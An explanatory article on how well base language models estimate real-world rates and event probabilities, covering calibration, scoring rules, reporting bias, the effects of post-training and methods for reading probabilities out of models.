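# Base models as forecasters: how well they estimate real-world probabilities and where they fail

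## What is a base model's probability, and how is it judged?

A base model is a large language model at the end of pretraining, when its developers have trained it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Further training then turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A base model outputs probabilities for how a text continues. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate how common something is in a society and, less often, how likely a future event is. They check the estimates against census counts and the outcomes of events, and compare them with estimates from chat models and human forecasters.

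A base model continues text, so a question about how many American adults own their home has to be written as an unfinished sentence, such as "Of 100 adults in the United States, the number who own their home is". The model will most likely continue it with a number. A user can ask a chat model directly, "What percentage of adults in the United States own their home?", and it will reply, perhaps with a figure, a source and a caveat.

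### Continuing a text and answering a question

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Software then picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. After the word "is" in the sentence above, a base model might put 0.15 on "65", 0.04 on "53" and a good deal on words like "about" (these figures are invented). In pretraining, developers run the model over real documents and adjust its parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, whether or not the text is true.

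Strictly, a base model's probability is about text. The 0.15 on "65" is the model's estimate of how often a document with this opening continues with "65", not a rate of home ownership. Researchers use several methods to get from one to the other, and these do not always agree. In one common method, the token probability can stand for the rate directly. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) turned US census records into short written descriptions, added a question about whether the person earned more or less than $50,000, with the answers labelled A and B, and compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Among people for whom the model gives the higher income a probability of 0.3, one can then check whether about 30% earn it.

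Post-training changes the model's training objective. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on example requests paired with good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback to strengthen the kinds of answers people prefer. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several chat models trained in roughly this way, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, with their base models. These pairs allow the cleanest comparison available because both models share the same pretraining. Many commercial models have no public base version, however, so Cruz and colleagues could test OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only in its chat form.

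A completion prompt is text whose natural continuation is the wanted answer, such as an unfinished sentence, the opening of a news report or a half-completed form. A fair comparison of base and instruction-tuned models has to account for the different prompt formats that suit them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first gave both kinds of model identical sentence completions. Because this could put the instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, a follow-up experiment rephrased the items as questions for 21 of them, in the template each model's developers had used in training.

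The gap between formats can be large. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B, prompted by completion, scored 0.116 higher on recall of facts than the instruction-tuned version prompted by chat. It scored higher on every type of fact tested, even though the chat version was given a detailed prompt, worked examples and yes-or-no follow-up questions. The comparison changes both the model and the interface, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. It also measures only recall of facts, and a model could recall facts well but estimate rates poorly.

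The forecasting literature can be confusing because researchers often call the model they fine-tune "the base model", whatever training it has already had. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the unmodified GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had already post-trained. *Future-as-Label* (2026), an earlier paper from Turtel's company, Lightning Rod Labs, calls Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched on a "pretrained baseline". *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) labels Phi-4 and a small DeepSeek-R1 model "Base", though both follow instructions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses "base" in a single paragraph for both a pretrained model and the starting point for fine-tuning. Its model began as the Qwen 2.5-14B "base checkpoint",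 was instruction-tuned on 800,000 samples of reasoning, and then served "as the base model" for the experiments.

Someone looking for the forecasting skill of base models in these papers will mostly find results for chat models. Below, "base model" means a model that has been pretrained but has had no chat or instruction training. All other models are called post-trained or chat models, even when an experiment uses them as its starting point.

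### Rates and single events

A forecast can estimate a rate, meaning the share of a population that has some property or how often a type of event happens. It can also give the probability of one particular event. For example, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test of AI forecasters, includes the question "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?"

A question about a rate has a right answer that someone can count, provided the question names the population. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Vacancies and Homeownership* release for the third quarter of 2026 gives a homeownership rate of 65.5%, which is the share of occupied housing units whose owner lives there. Hembre, Horowitz and Xu (2026), in *New homeownership measure puts people first*, counted people for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and found that 53% of adults own their home. They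 illustrate the gap with an imaginary street of five houses. Owners live in four of them, so the usual rate is 80%, but only seven of the street's 14 adults (including grown children, parents and lodgers) are owners, so the rate among adults is 50%. The completion prompt above says "of 100 adults", so its right answer is 53. A base model that continued with "65" would be repeating the figure that presumably appears far more often in its training text.

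A rate of this kind, taken before anything is known about the particular case, is called a base rate. A single event has no such count. It either happens or doesn't, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) makes this point to explain why tests of forecasters need so many questions. A short calculation shows that if the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who always says 70% needs about 340 independent questions before the expected lead over one who always says 60% reaches two standard errors on the Brier score, the usual measure of error.

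The two tasks are connected because a good forecast of one event usually starts from a rate. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when the question is whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer is almost always no, because such institutions move slowly. A forecaster who knows this would start near zero and adjust for the details of the case. In their prompt for Phi-4, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger ask the model to reconsider its first estimate in light of factors such as the "base rate of the event".

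Choosing which base rate to start from takes judgment. Of all the questions Bosse and colleagues generated, 29% resolved yes, close to the roughly 30% on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the rate was near zero for the subset about announced plans. Post-trained models' forecasts do not reliably match even the overall rate. The five models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%.

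The census test of Cruz and colleagues falls between the two tasks. Each score concerns one described person's income, but the test set included 160,000 people, so the researchers could compare the scores with real frequencies.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

A hypothetical parliament considers 100 bills, of which 20 become law. The government sponsors 40 of the bills, including all 20 that pass. Four forecasters estimate each bill's probability of becoming law. Ann says 20% for every bill, and Ben says 50%. Cleo says 50% for the government's bills and 0% for the others, while Dev says 90% and 10%.

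| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: always 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben: always 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Cleo: 50% or 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Dev: 90% or 10% | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.875 |

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance should happen. Ann and Cleo are both perfectly calibrated. For example, 20% of the bills Ann put at 20% passed. But her forecasts are useless for telling which bills will pass. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model is calibrated by definition if it outputs the average rate for every case.

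The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far forecasts depart from calibration. The forecasts are sorted into groups of similar probability, usually ten. The ECE is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each group, weighted by group size. For Dev, the gaps are 40 points on 40 bills and 10 points on 60, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.22. The result depends somewhat on the grouping, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Cruz and colleagues used bins of equal width, for example, while *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* uses bins with equal numbers of forecasts.

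The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bill that passed had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen bill that failed, with ties counting one half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Cleo and Dev both have an AUC of 0.875 because they put the bills in the same order, and AUC ignores the size of the probabilities. Real models can rank well but be very badly calibrated. On the income task, the chat version of Google's Gemma 7B had an AUC of 0.84 but an ECE of 0.61. A simple statistical model that Cruz and colleagues fitted to 1.5 million census records had a lower AUC of 0.79.

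The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. If an event has chance q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which reaches its minimum of q(1 − q) when p equals q. When q is 0.2, the minimum is 0.16, which is Ann's score. Ben scores 0.25 because he always says 50%, which gives that score whatever happens.

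A raw Brier score therefore means little without the base rate. Dev's 0.17 is far better than the 0.25 of an uninformed guess but worse than Ann's score, even though only Dev can tell the bills apart. Published scores, including the following ones for post-trained models, should likewise be compared with a constant forecast at the base rate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the questions of Bosse and colleagues, against about 0.207 for the constant forecast, a 35% reduction in error. GPT-OSS-120B, before Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained it further, scored 0.186 against about 0.204, a 9% reduction. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) scored four Claude models at 0.183 to 0.192 on questions from the betting site Polymarket, against about 0.216 for the constant forecast. The best of the four reduced the error by 15%. These percentages do not rank the models, because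 the question sets differed and so did the information supplied. Gemini could draw on web research, while the Claude models saw only the question.

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the ingredients of a Brier score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute it, one groups the forecasts as for the ECE. With N forecasts in all, and nₖ forecasts in group k whose average is fₖ and whose observed frequency is oₖ, and with ō for the overall base rate, the terms are:

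- reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is high when the groups have very different outcome rates, meaning the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a forecaster who always forecasts the base rate has a resolution of zero. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. (Bosse and colleagues call reliability "calibration" and resolution "refinement".) For the parliament the uncertainty is 0.16. Cleo's score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.10. Dev has the same resolution, but his overconfidence gives him a reliability of 0.07, so his score is 0.17.

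The decomposition can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. Li and colleagues split their questions by date, into events that models could have read about in training and events too late for that. Claude Opus had a better Brier score on the late group, 0.193 against 0.207, but its lead over a constant forecast at the base rate was slightly smaller, 0.022 against 0.026. Its reliability improved from 0.023 to 0.012, while its resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034. The Brier score improved because the late questions had a more lopsided mix of outcomes, which lowered their uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215.

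## Why might learning to continue text teach a model how often things happen?

One reason to trust a base model's probabilities is that pretraining reduces its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on the actual token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimizes its expected loss by matching the true frequency of each possible next token. A model that came close to this over an enormous body of text would have learned a great many frequencies.

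### The argument from log loss

Imagine that the words "The test came back" occur 1,000 times in the training text, and that writers continue with "positive" 300 times and with "negative" 700 times. A model that gives "positive" the probability p and "negative" the rest has an average loss of

L(p) = −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0.3.

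| Probability given to "positive" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 |

The same calculation works for any frequency and any number of possible tokens. Nobody has to label the data or write down the 30%. In practice, most passages longer than a few words occur only once, so a model has to pool similar passages, and the quality of its probabilities depends on how well it does this.

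The calculation describes the best possible predictor, but training can only find predictors that the model can express. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that the argument can then fail. In its counterexample, half the cases are negative, with a measurement x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true chance of a positive is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives the wrong probability almost everywhere. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

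Researchers have proved that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its output probabilities with others would lower its expected loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, changing those 70% predictions to 60% would cut the average loss on them from 0.696 to 0.673. A large network could learn a correction this simple, so one that has trained long enough on enough data should have few such corrections left to make. This last step is a plausible but unproven heuristic for neural networks.

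A model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris" for the capital of France, so the probability of one token is not always the probability of an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with base and instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest.

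Their explanation requires that the model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. This condition failed when base models worked through mathematics problems step by step, because the answer depended on reasoning they had not yet generated, and the models became badly calibrated. On grade-school problems they were underconfident: the most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the 50 answers. The log-loss argument therefore offers much less support for a probability that a base model gives after reasoning at length about an event.

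Calibration of this kind also does not make a model truthful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts without any pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. A calibrated model that has not learned a birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so it often generates a false one. They prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be a poor model of the text.

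### Is a calibrated text a calibrated world?

The 30% in the calculation above is the share of writers who put "positive" after those words, which could be quite different from the share of tests that come back positive.

In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4, a chat model, for probabilities on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. The model was overconfident. Events it put at 20% happened 35–40% of the time, and events it put at 80% happened 60–75%. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter, Tao Lin, replied that chat models have poor calibration whereas base models "in some cases" have perfect calibration. dynomight then offered a version of the log-loss argument as the reason, arguing that training on the next token gives calibrated tokens, that this carries over to calibrated percentages, and that later training destroys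 it.

Another commenter, Sune, disputed that learning to predict tokens accurately teaches a model to state accurate percentages. When a model writes "70%", the 70 is itself a token. Log loss trains the model to write it as often as people would in that context, so the percentage will be accurate only if the people who wrote the training text were accurate forecasters, which Sune thought very unlikely. justinpombrio added that if people round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that imitates them will too, which limits how well calibrated it can be. dynomight said Sune had convinced him completely.

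The objection is sound for written percentages. If columnists who write "a 90% chance" are right 60% of the time, a base model that imitates them perfectly will also be right 60% of the time when it writes that. Two participants cited OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that the base GPT-4 model was calibrated, but OpenAI had measured the probabilities of the answer letters on exam questions, so its result did not resolve Sune's puzzle about written percentages.

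Sune described a different procedure, which the log-loss argument would support. One writes the opening of a story that describes the situation, has the model continue it many times, and counts the continuations in which the event happens. Sune's conditions were that the details in the opening must be representative and that the training text must not favour one kind of ending, though the second is hard to meet.

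### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it occurs. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) attributes it to people's habit in conversation of leaving out what everyone can take for granted. In its counts from large bodies of text, objects with one typical colour appeared with a colour word less often than objects that come in several colours.

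The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose women make up 10% of an occupation and 1,000 of its members appear once each in the training text. Writers mention gender for 40% of the women ("a female plumber") and 5% of the men ("a male plumber").

| | Members | Gender mentioned | Gender not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Men | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Share who are women | 10% | 47% | 7% |

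Women make up 10% of the occupation, but writers are eight times as likely to mention gender for a woman, so 40 of the 85 people whose gender they mention, or 47%, are women. A base model with the lowest possible log loss on this text would put 47% on "female" and 53% on "male" whenever one of the two words comes next. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated to the text, but 47% is almost five times the actual share of women in the occupation.

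The bias depends on the prompt. People who write sentences like "Of 100 plumbers, the number who are women is" are mostly quoting a count, so a model that imitates them may give a number near 10. Training text also includes tables, census reports and encyclopedia entries, and learning to predict them can teach a model the real rates. The log-loss argument is strongest for prompts that resemble these documents.

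Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024) tested whether real writers behave like those in the example, using 37 occupations, in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* The title refers to an earlier experiment in which speakers almost always called a lone blue banana "the blue banana" but never called a yellow one "the yellow banana". If gender worked like colour, writers would specify "female" for carpenters and "male" for nurses. The researchers counted how often such words modified the occupation names in about 119 billion tokens of Reddit comments and 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and compared the counts with American labour statistics for 2023.

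They found little sign of the blue-banana pattern. An occupation's gender imbalance had almost no correlation with how often writers mentioned gender (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often the more women an occupation employed, with a correlation of about 0.5, and this held for both "female" and "male". So Reddit users do tend to specify that a nurse is male, as the theory predicts, but they are also more likely to write "female" before "nurse" than before "carpenter". The relationship was much weaker on Wikipedia. In 80 Reddit threads that the researchers coded by hand, offensive language was more common around occupations like nursing than around ones like carpentry, so something other than surprise prompts many of the mentions.

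The 40% and 5% in the example above assume that writers mark the rarer gender, which the study found to be a poor general rule. But the 47% depends on how often writers mark gender for women relative to men within a single occupation, and correlations across occupations don't reveal that ratio. The ratio is also hard to measure, because a text that mentions only "a carpenter" usually doesn't show the person's gender. Ju and colleagues had to assume that the people in the text had the same mix of genders as the workforce.

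The study rules out a standard correction to a base model's probabilities. If writers mentioned gender for 5% of the women and 40% of the men, the same occupation would appear to be 1.4% female. Without knowing the mention rates for a given occupation, a user cannot tell whether the text overstates or understates the share of women.

Larger models may be less affected by reporting bias. Earlier work had repeatedly found that small pretrained models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 exaggerate the bias in their training text. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, and the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 overcame some of this exaggeration. But colour is a favourable case, because a model can work out that bananas are yellow from many indirect clues. To estimate the share of women among plumbers,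 it has to get a number approximately right.

### News, fiction and unstated populations

Reporting bias also affects events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that how often people describe an event is an unreliable guide to how often it happens, because they tend to write about the extraordinary rather than the trivial. In news, for example, almost nobody writes "Flight 212 left Denver at 9:40 with 143 passengers on board" about a flight that landed on time. A base model given that sentence as a prompt would therefore be right to predict that the text continues with an emergency, because the sentence is strong evidence of what kind of document it comes from.

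Fiction also biases a model's estimates. A character in a novel who announces a foolproof plan will probably see it fail, and a couple who quarrel early in a romance will probably marry by the end. Sune's procedure samples many endings to a story about an election, so it measures how such stories end rather than how real elections do. The opening paragraph also partly determines whether the model continues the text as a thriller or a news report.

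A prompt may also leave open which population and which year it refers to. The two American homeownership rates given earlier show how much the choice of population matters. Ju and colleagues list similar mismatches among the limits of their study: Wikipedia over-represents famous people, and the labour statistics cover only the United States in 2023, while the text was written over decades. A base model's training data has all of these features.

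The year matters most for rates that change. Suppose that women's share of an occupation rose steadily from 10% in 1990 to 30% in 2020, and that every year contributed the same amount of text. A model asked to complete "the share of women is" with no date could reasonably spread its probability from 10% to 30%, with an average of 20%, which was the right figure in 2005. That spread mostly reflects uncertainty about which year the document comes from, rather than uncertainty about the present share. Adding a date and a country to the prompt narrows the spread if the training text has enough documents from that time and place.

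The training text also contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues count as a separate reason why base models make false statements. For example, OpenAI reports that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The large improvement came with post-training, after which the model, asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, no longer picked "You can't teach an old dog new tricks."

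### What post-training optimises instead

Supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, still uses log loss, so the argument for calibration carries over, but to the frequencies in the example answers. Reinforcement learning instead makes highly rated answers more likely, whether a person or a scoring program rates them.

Suppose a model is trained on a two-option question with a reward of 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that option B has a 60% chance of being correct given everything the model has learned. If the model answers B with probability p, it earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p points on average. This is highest when p is 1, so the reward pushes the model towards always answering B. Under log loss, the best value of p would be 0.6, which matches the actual chance that B is correct.

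Human raters are subtler than this scheme and may reward an honest "I'm not sure". But Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are rewarding guesses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that developers measure accuracy but mostly don't measure calibration, so training improves accuracy and worsens calibration.

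The earliest evidence on large models comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave multiple-choice questions to Anthropic's base models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and measured the probability each model assigned to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. A chat model that Anthropic had trained from these base models with reinforcement learning looked very badly calibrated.

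The researchers largely fixed the model's calibration on three tests by raising its temperature, a setting that flattens its probabilities, to 2.5. This raises every probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a split of 95% to 5% becomes about 76% to 24%. Because the same temperature helped on all three tests, reinforcement learning seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence in a consistent way. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause errors that changing the temperature could not fix.

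OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published a year later, contains the best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version. It plots each model's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's curve runs close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, while the post-trained model's curve departs from it significantly. OpenAI never released the base model publicly, so most outsiders could not repeat the test.

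Nakkiran and colleagues compared three public versions of Mistral 7B to separate the effects of the stages of post-training. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the third version, which was significantly miscalibrated. That version had also undergone direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. The log-loss argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one family of small models.

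In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions and found all of them miscalibrated to some degree. In the 2024 version of the paper, which covered 14 models and five sets of questions, most models were clearly overconfident. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models). Confidence still helped predict which answers were correct. For GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 86% of the time. Plaut and colleagues tested no base models, so their case that post-training causes the overconfidence relies on earlier results from Kadavath and colleagues.

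Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. They drew 12 answers to each question and treated the spread of the answers as the model's uncertainty. They call their measure calibration, but it is an AUC, which measures how well the model's uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones.

| Llama 2 7B (AUC) | Base, one wording | Chat, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, six wordings |
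|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.681 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

The base model ranked its answers better throughout. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question helped the chat model a good deal but barely helped the base model. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training had tied the chat model's answers more closely to the exact wording. However, the difference in sensitivity was modest. With two paraphrases of each TriviaQA question, wording accounted for 38% of the chat model's uncertainty and 34% of the base model's. A model unaffected by wording would have scored about 17%, so a single phrasing of a question is an unreliable basis for a probability even with a base model.

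One study points the other way, on a different measure. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether the randomness of a model's generated text matches its log loss on human-written text. Instruction tuning reduced the error on this measure in most of the model families tested. Llama 3 was the exception, and the researchers suspected a fault in its configuration. The result matters for any method that samples long continuations and counts how they end. Log loss trains a model to continue human writing, but in a long continuation the model is increasingly continuing its own, so a base model with well-calibrated next-token probabilities can still drift over several hundred tokens.

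Because base models are usually better calibrated on short answers, researchers have started using them as a reference for correcting chat models. *DiCal* (2026) adjusts the temperature of a post-trained model by comparing its predictions with those of the pretrained model, without using labelled answers.

### Why exam questions are a special case

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer. Plaut and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions to avoid having to judge partly correct answers. Using such questions keeps the experiments clean but limits what they can show about rates and events.

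When a document prints an exam question, four lettered options and the word "Answer", the next token is nearly always the correct letter, because the writer had the answer key. A base model that matches the frequencies in such documents is therefore also calibrated to the truth. Reporting bias doesn't arise here, since writers don't leave out an exam answer because it is unremarkable. In text about a plane's arrival or a plumber's gender, however, what comes next depends on what the writer thought worth mentioning.

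A model's probability can reflect gaps in its knowledge or an outcome that isn't settled yet. When a model gives 70% to an answer on a chemistry exam, it is uncertain because it hasn't fully learned the chemistry, and a model trained on more text could correctly give 99%. When it gives 70% to a bill passing next year, the outcome may still be undecided, in which case no amount of training text would justify 99%. A model that knew every exam answer would be perfectly calibrated on exams by giving 100% each time, but that would provide no evidence about its forecasts of bills.

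Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues predict it only for questions that resemble a reasonable share of the pretraining text, and small departures from such questions can make it worse. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even their largest base model gave the new option too little probability, including when the prompt contained worked examples.

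Another experiment in the same paper tested whether calibration carries over from one task to another. The researchers fine-tuned the 52-billion-parameter base model, using only trivia questions, to estimate the chance that it would answer a question correctly. Its estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, they were uniformly too low, and their Brier score was 0.431, far worse than always saying 50%. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training improved that score to 0.108. Because calibration initially failed to carry over even between two tasks with right answers, good calibration on trivia is weak evidence that the same model will be well calibrated on incomes or elections.

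## How is a probability read out of a model, and do the methods agree?

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, but forecasting an event or a rate requires a single number. Researchers get that number in four main ways. They compare the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No", do the same for the letters of labelled options, have the model write a percentage, or generate many continuations and count how they end. For the same model and question, the results can differ by tens of percentage points.

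### Comparing "Yes" with "No"

Sempere (2023), in *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, gives the simplest recipe. One takes a question with two answers, such as "At the end of 2023, will Vladimir Putin be President of Russia?", adds "Yes/No" in brackets, and reads off the probabilities of the possible next tokens without generating any text. The forecast is

P(event) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

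where each term adds together the capitalised and lower-case spellings.

Sempere also considered comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences, such as "Putin will be president in 2023" and "Putin will not be president in 2023". If the first is nine times as probable as the second, the forecast is 90%. But a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the extra word "not" tends to make the second sentence less probable regardless of the facts. Sempere called GPT-3's forecasts "quite mediocre" and stopped refining the prompts. Sempere wrote only "GPT-3", which then covered both base and instruction-tuned models.

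The formula assumes that answers beginning with other words would divide between yes and no in the same proportion as "Yes" and "No" themselves. Suppose the question is whether a closed bridge will reopen by June, and the model puts 0.03 on "Yes" and 0.09 on "No". The forecast is 0.03/0.12, or 25%. The other 88% of the probability went to words such as "The", "It" or "Officials", which could also open an answer. Counting those answers could put the forecast anywhere from 3%, if they all amounted to a no, to 91%, if they all amounted to a yes.

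Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the probability a model puts outside the listed answers could change which one it ranks first. In their example, someone wants to submerge themselves in water, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" would still win even if all of the remainder went to synonyms of "puddle". In the bridge example the remainder is 0.88 and the gap is only 0.06, so counting synonyms could change the winner.

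Listing the options in the prompt is an easy way to reduce the probability that falls outside them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried it on six models from 2020 to 2022, three of them base models. With lettered options and one worked example, nearly 100% of the probability fell on the options for every model. On the MMLU exam questions, showing a model the options without the question was enough to raise their combined probability from zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more points, although it improved accuracy by about 12 points. A high total therefore shows that the model has picked up the format, not that it has weighed the answers.

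Listing the answer options in the prompt sometimes made base models less accurate. OPT 30B and the smaller of the two GPT-3 base models were most accurate when the prompt did not show the options, even though the options then had the least probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise users of base models to leave the options out and to divide each answer's probability by the probability it has without the question. The division corrects for answers that are common strings in any context. But the resulting scores can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities and cannot be used directly as forecasts.

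### Lettered options and their order

With lettered options, the prompt lists "A. Yes" and "B. No" and ends with "Answer:". The forecast is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). Cruz and colleagues used this method on census records. The model gives almost all its probability to the two letters, but the forecast can depend heavily on which option comes first.

The same thing happens with "Yes" and "No". In the bridge example, suppose one swaps the order in the brackets to "No/Yes", and the model now puts 0.09 on "Yes" and 0.11 on "No". The forecast becomes 0.09/0.20, or 45%, and the usual remedy is to average the two orders:

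(25% + 45%) / 2 = 35%

Averaging the two probabilities is correct if the order of the options lowers the forecast by 10 points in one case and raises it by 10 in the other. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 34%, and pooling the raw probabilities gives 0.12/0.32, or 37.5%. These differences are small compared with the 20-point gap between the two orders. Averaging also doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for the word "No" itself. Four options have 24 possible orders, so researchers usually try only a few.

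Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, measured how the order and labelling of options affect models' answers. They had ten instruction-tuned models answer political survey questions as individual people from the United States or Germany, and compared eight ways of getting an answer over 32 million simulated responses. They presented each question with its options written out or labelled, in the original or reversed order, and measured agreement between these versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, reading the first token's probabilities gave a kappa of 0.27, while having the model output one valid option in a fixed format gave 0.74.

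The token-based methods were also often worse at matching the answers of real subgroups, such as women or the residents of one state. The closest match in three of the four surveys came from having the model write out a probability for every option. Compared with reading the first token, this method reduced the share of answers assigned to the wrong option by about 22 percentage points for the 2017 German election and 30 for the 2025 one. For the 2016 American election, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Having the model reason before answering did not consistently help.

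Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys, but they tested no base models. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain the result, since it trains models on tasks with a fixed output format and leaves their token probabilities poorly aligned with human answers. If so, the advice may not apply to base models.

### Writing the number down

Another method is to have the model write the probability itself. In Sempere's version, the question ends with "Probability in %:" and the model continues with a number. This did poorly on its own and somewhat better with a template that worked through a base rate first. The template's example estimates the chance of a schism in the Catholic Church. About 40 schisms in 2,000 years give a rate of 2% a year, and four in the last century give 4%, so the forecaster starts at 3% and raises it to 5% because of tension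 between Rome and the German church.

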